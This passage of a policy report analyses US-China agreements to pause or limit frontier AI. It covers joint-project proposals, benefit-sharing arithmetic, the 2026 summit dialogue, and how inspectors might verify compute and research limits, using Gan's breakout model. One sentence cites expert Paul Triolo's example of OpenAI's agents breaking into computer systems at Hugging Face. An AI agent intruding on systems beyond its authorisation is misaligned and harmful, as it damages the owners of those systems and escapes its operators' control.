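Rivals could also build the capability together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Miles Brundage has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would also have been a joint project, since it was to research bombs itself as well as run the plants.

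A joint project would remove the reason to cut safety work to beat a rival. But scientists from every member country would learn how to build the system, so a country that left could continue alone, only slightly behind the leader. Britain, an American ally, put its bomb program into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped America from sharing atomic secrets with anyone. Britain then had to build its own bomb. China would have more reason than Britain did to expect America to cut it off.

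The main proposals differ most in how they treat what the leader already has:

| | Baruch Plan | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | UN members | America and China, then all other states | America and China, then all other states | Any state that joins |
| What it bans | National work that could lead to a bomb | Large training runs and frontier research | New training at first, and later secret research and a race to superintelligence | Advanced AI outside the consortium |
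| Threshold | Any activity dangerous to world security | 10²⁴ calculations | Pause at the level of top human experts | Left open |
| Leader's existing capability | America keeps its bombs until the late stages | Stays in use, with little further training | Weights stay private, but rivals see the methods | Left open |
| How it ends | No planned end | When researchers can build superintelligence safely | Restart in 2040 | No planned end |

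### What the leader would have to give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty gives up America's lead. A limit on training makes America's larger supply of chips much less useful, and Plan A would show China how American models work. China would give up its chance of catching up on its own, which is worth less because China is behind.

In Gan's model, both countries gain from pausing together because they face less danger and spend less on development. Neither loses ground to the other, so the leader needs no extra payment to agree. But each is still tempted to advance in secret, and a race by both remains a stable outcome. The model also assumes that a pause preserves both countries' positions, whereas under Plan A, published methods would help the follower more than the leader.

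Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning it if the race doesn't end in disaster. A race has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and an agreement would cut that to 10%. The leader expects 48 from racing, so it should accept any agreement that gives it at least about 53% of the benefits. The follower expects 12 and should settle for as little as about 13%. Many deals would suit both, but an equal split would not, because the leader would expect only 45 from it. The leader would accept equal shares only if it thought its chance of winning was 75% or less.

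A leader that is unsure of winning can offer better terms. Its rival also has more reason to trust the offer, because the rival could still resume racing if the leader broke its promise. The deal Aschenbrenner proposes would come only once America was clearly winning, when China would have the least reason to trust it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for scrapping existing weapons, is an example of an earlier offer that worked. America was building enough battleships to overtake Britain as the leading naval power. In November 1921 it offered to give up that lead and scrap 30 large warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made cuts as well. Britain accepted equality with America, and Japan, the weaker party, accepted three tons of large warships for every five that each of them kept. The limits lasted until Japan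 left at the end of 1936. But battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide, so each navy could be fairly sure that the others were complying.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors think America's lead would help to persuade China, since falling behind becomes more frightening as AI improves. In the example above, a larger lead makes the follower willing to accept less, but it also makes the leader demand more, so the American government may be the harder one to persuade. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that America acts in its own and the world's best interests, though Kokotajlo and his coauthors do expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose the most power.

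### What America and China have agreed

The two governments have started with much smaller measures. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

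The two accounts of the summit also use different terms. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September, as The Express Tribune reported it, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

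A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It requires neither side to give up any capability, which helps explain why they could agree on it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than these limited results. He said China is close enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up.

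Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that agreement in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but so far it rests on Bessent's description alone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed with the aim but warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

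Neither government has agreed to slow the development of AI. At the APEC summit, Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". Some American politicians want much more regulation, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

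Cold War diplomacy also began with modest steps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They agreed on the first limits on their long-range missiles nine years later.

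## Checking compliance, and how long a pause could hold

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their long-range missiles in 1972 partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Satellites can also spot a large data center, but they can't show how many chips are inside or whether those chips are training a banned model. An agreement on AI would probably need inspectors, who would have to enter buildings that hold some of a country's most valuable secrets.

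Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors must confirm both that a state's chips did the work it declared and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. The second task is harder because it means proving a negative, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) counts among the main challenges.

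### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. In the simplest method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they visit declared data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Chips that transmit their locations would save many visits, but they require secure hardware that inspectors can trust.

A state could cheat by leaving chips off its declaration, especially ones it bought before anyone kept careful records. Plan A aims to track 98.5% of all chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million advanced AI chips, the untracked 1.5% would come to 300,000, enough for a large secret program if one state held them all.

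### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors in a declared data center would first try to account for all its computing power. They could compare the work its owner declares with the building's electricity use and heat. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for on-site inspectors and for measuring both power and heat, and it cites the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses at nuclear plants.

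The treaty would also allow limits on the connections between chips. Slow connections hinder training a large model more than answering customers' questions, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions takes much less traffic. This safeguard could weaken over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better distributed training methods may let a state combine many small clusters, including ones too small for inspectors to monitor.

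To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it on another computer and compare the results. If they re-ran one in every thousand computations, a state that had falsified 1,000 computations would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that had falsified 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. But results can differ even when a state hasn't cheated, and a state that does cheat could write code designed to pass the test while doing something else.

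Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of check that could back each other up. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they were independent, the six together would have an 88% chance of catching it.

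The three methods that rely on people could start with little preparation and would catch 66% on the same assumption. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. They interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, which RAND published before formal peer review. Plan A allows one to two years to develop the technology it needs.

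Even perfect monitoring of chips would leave inspectors unsure what a model can do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, but finds that researchers can't yet reliably prove to outsiders how a model works inside. A limit on the number of calculations is therefore much easier to check than a limit on ability, such as Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts.

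### Research leaves fewer traces

The draft treaty's ban on frontier research would be harder to check than its limits on training, because much research needs few chips. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

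A state would still need many more chips to use its discoveries than to make them in small experiments. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at a larger scale, and a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. Inspectors could therefore check the code of every run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. This would stop a state from testing an idea in a basement and then using it in a declared data center, but not from using it in a large hidden one.

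Other checks would focus on people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. The treaty organization could station auditors in their companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. It could also pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

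Whistleblower programs and interviews would be fairly easy to set up. Software that reads a company's code and flags banned research would take longer, because inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and hadn't fooled the software. Legal powers to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

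Automation would weaken all these personnel checks. Suppose each person in a secret program has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. A program with 1,000 staff would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret that year. If AI did most of the research and only 50 people knew about the program, it would have a 78% chance of staying secret. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for this reason, and is unsure how easily governments could verify limits on research.

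Plan A relies more on its rule of open research, which *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the "beating heart" of the scheme. Open research would expose dangerous work by companies that obey the rules, but inspectors would have to find a secret program some other way.

### When inspections make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections revealing enough to prove a state is complying may also show a rival where to attack or what weaknesses to exploit.

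In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a failed one, S is the value of the deal it would forfeit, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. Success reveals the cheating too, which is why λ appears on the left. With S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 10%, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of exposing the effort. If λ is 20%, because the weapon is quicker to build, the necessary chance rises to about 88%.

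Monitoring also has an upper limit, because the monitoring state might learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If this happened once monitoring could expose half of all secret efforts, a deal would be possible for the slower weapon but not for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this problem, the inspected state could safely open everything, so some deal is always possible, even when a decisive prize makes cheating very tempting.

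Their historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Iraq feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and it also wanted to keep Iran unsure about its weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit large warships in that period, because spies could count them. In the 1980s, the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles only after they judged that the risk of exposure was small.

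AI makes the problem worse, partly because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart. Developers can also move the work between sites, and a data center holds model weights, training methods and customers' data alongside what inspectors came to see. The leader has more valuable secrets to lose, and a visit that helped the follower copy its system would defeat the purpose of the agreement. A more closed state like China also has reasons to refuse inspections, since inspectors might learn about its economy, its military or corruption among officials.

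### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Engineers hope to check compliance without revealing a state's secrets to inspectors. A sealed computer at the site, which both countries guard, could check the records of a training run and report little more than whether the state had complied. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such a system needn't catch every violation. A cheating state wants to avoid detection, so a high enough chance of exposure may deter it, provided the system doesn't make the site easier to spy on.

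Sealed computers would protect large secrets better than small ones. If a faulty device leaked 1,000 bits a second, it would take about 500 years to send out a trillion model weights at two bytes each, but under 20 seconds to send a page describing a new training method. Sealed computers also do not hide the location of a data center, although a rival could probably find a large one by satellite anyway.

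Nobody has yet shown that such a system works against a capable state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a first design and invites experts to look for flaws on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The personnel checks are ready sooner, but they are the most likely to bring foreign inspectors into contact with people who know secrets.

### A shrinking response window

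Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Gan uses the term "breakout" for a secret advance during a pause. The response window is the time the leader has to discover a breakout and restart before the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped.

In Gan's example, both countries stop developing more capable AI when the follower is six months behind, but both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that starts a year into the pause therefore has four times as much computing power as one that starts on the first day. It can catch up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries is still six months.

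Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, while one that gets caught ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating and complying are therefore equally attractive if the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

A shorter window requires faster and more expensive monitoring to give the same 32% chance. Monitoring costs each country about 10.34 divided by the length of the window in months, using Gan's figures. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing and racing, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

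| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Gan also calculates how the date changes with other assumptions:

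| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Fails from the start |

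Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. The date for cheaper monitoring comes from the example's assumption that the pause lasts 36 months. A new breakout begun at month 31.8 or later could not succeed before the pause would end.

### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and other reasonable choices give very different dates. The game assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. These risks are lower than in Gan's underlying model, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

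Under that model's original risk assumptions, a race is so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the 75% risk is lowered to 25%, a race is less dangerous, so the countries gain less by avoiding it and the agreement fails almost immediately.

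Some governments would also want a much better chance of catching a breakout. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a rival who calculates correctly, but a rival who cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

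Monitoring in the game takes only money and effort. Gan leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections could expose a country to attack. If each country counted that exposure as a loss of 0.5, it would be willing to spend only 1.0 on monitoring, and the agreement could hold only until about month 6.

Other assumptions may make the dates too early. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In the example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first, so the follower's lead would matter only if the follower could use it quickly. The game also leaves out repeated dealings between the two countries, which could make cooperation easier.

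The game shows only that cooperation is possible, because a race by both countries is also a stable outcome. Gan's working paper is new and has not been peer reviewed, and Gan used an AI system to help derive the algebra and write the code. The shrinking window follows from simple assumptions and is more convincing than any of the dates.

### Could a pause last five years?

Extending Gan's equation to month 60, when Plan A's pause would end, gives a catch-up time of only about one month. If monitoring cost half as much, the required window would be 3.45 months, but even then the agreement could hold for only about three years.

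Plan A's pause would also come later in development than Gan's, which begins when AI can automate programming. In Gan's model, AI at the level of top experts makes research ten times as fast with the same compute, so a gap of the same size would close sooner under Plan A.

But Gan assumes that a cheating follower can use its full research program. If inspectors were watching most of its chips, the follower could use only the hidden ones. In Gan's model, a secret program with 1.5% of the follower's compute would need about six doublings, or 36 months, to match the research speed Gan assumes. That would move the date from month 18.9 to about month 55, close to the end of Plan A's pause.

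This estimate is too optimistic if one state has most of the hidden chips. If China had a tenth of the world's chips and all of the untracked 1.5%, the hidden chips would equal 15% of its own supply, and the date would be about month 35. Accurate chip counts may therefore help sustain a long pause as much as quick detection does, because they limit how fast a cheating state can advance. Plan A predicts that it would be about ten years before states could build computing power that nobody can track.

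Governments could also agree on a shorter pause and decide later whether to extend it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a pause of fixed length, after which a new organization would set the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. Gan suggests an earlier restart date, or requiring inspectors to detect violations faster as the pause goes on.

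### Capping compute

The window shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing, so governments could try to stop or slow that growth. If both countries froze their total compute on the first day of the pause, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, no matter when the follower cheated. If they let compute double once a year instead of twice, the catch-up time would stay above 6.89 months for about three and a half years.

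A cap on new chips would be easier to verify than most limits, because only a few companies, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, make advanced chips. But it would be harder to negotiate, because it would preserve America's large advantage in compute over China. It would also leave both countries with fewer chips for ordinary AI services, which they could expand under a pause that didn't cap chips.

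Better algorithms could undo much of the benefit of a cap on chips. If a secret program's algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the rate cited in the draft treaty, the effective computing power of a fixed stock of chips would double every seven or eight months, nearly the growth that Gan assumes. A cap would gain much time only if governments could also enforce limits on research, which may be hard because some useful experiments need only eight chips.
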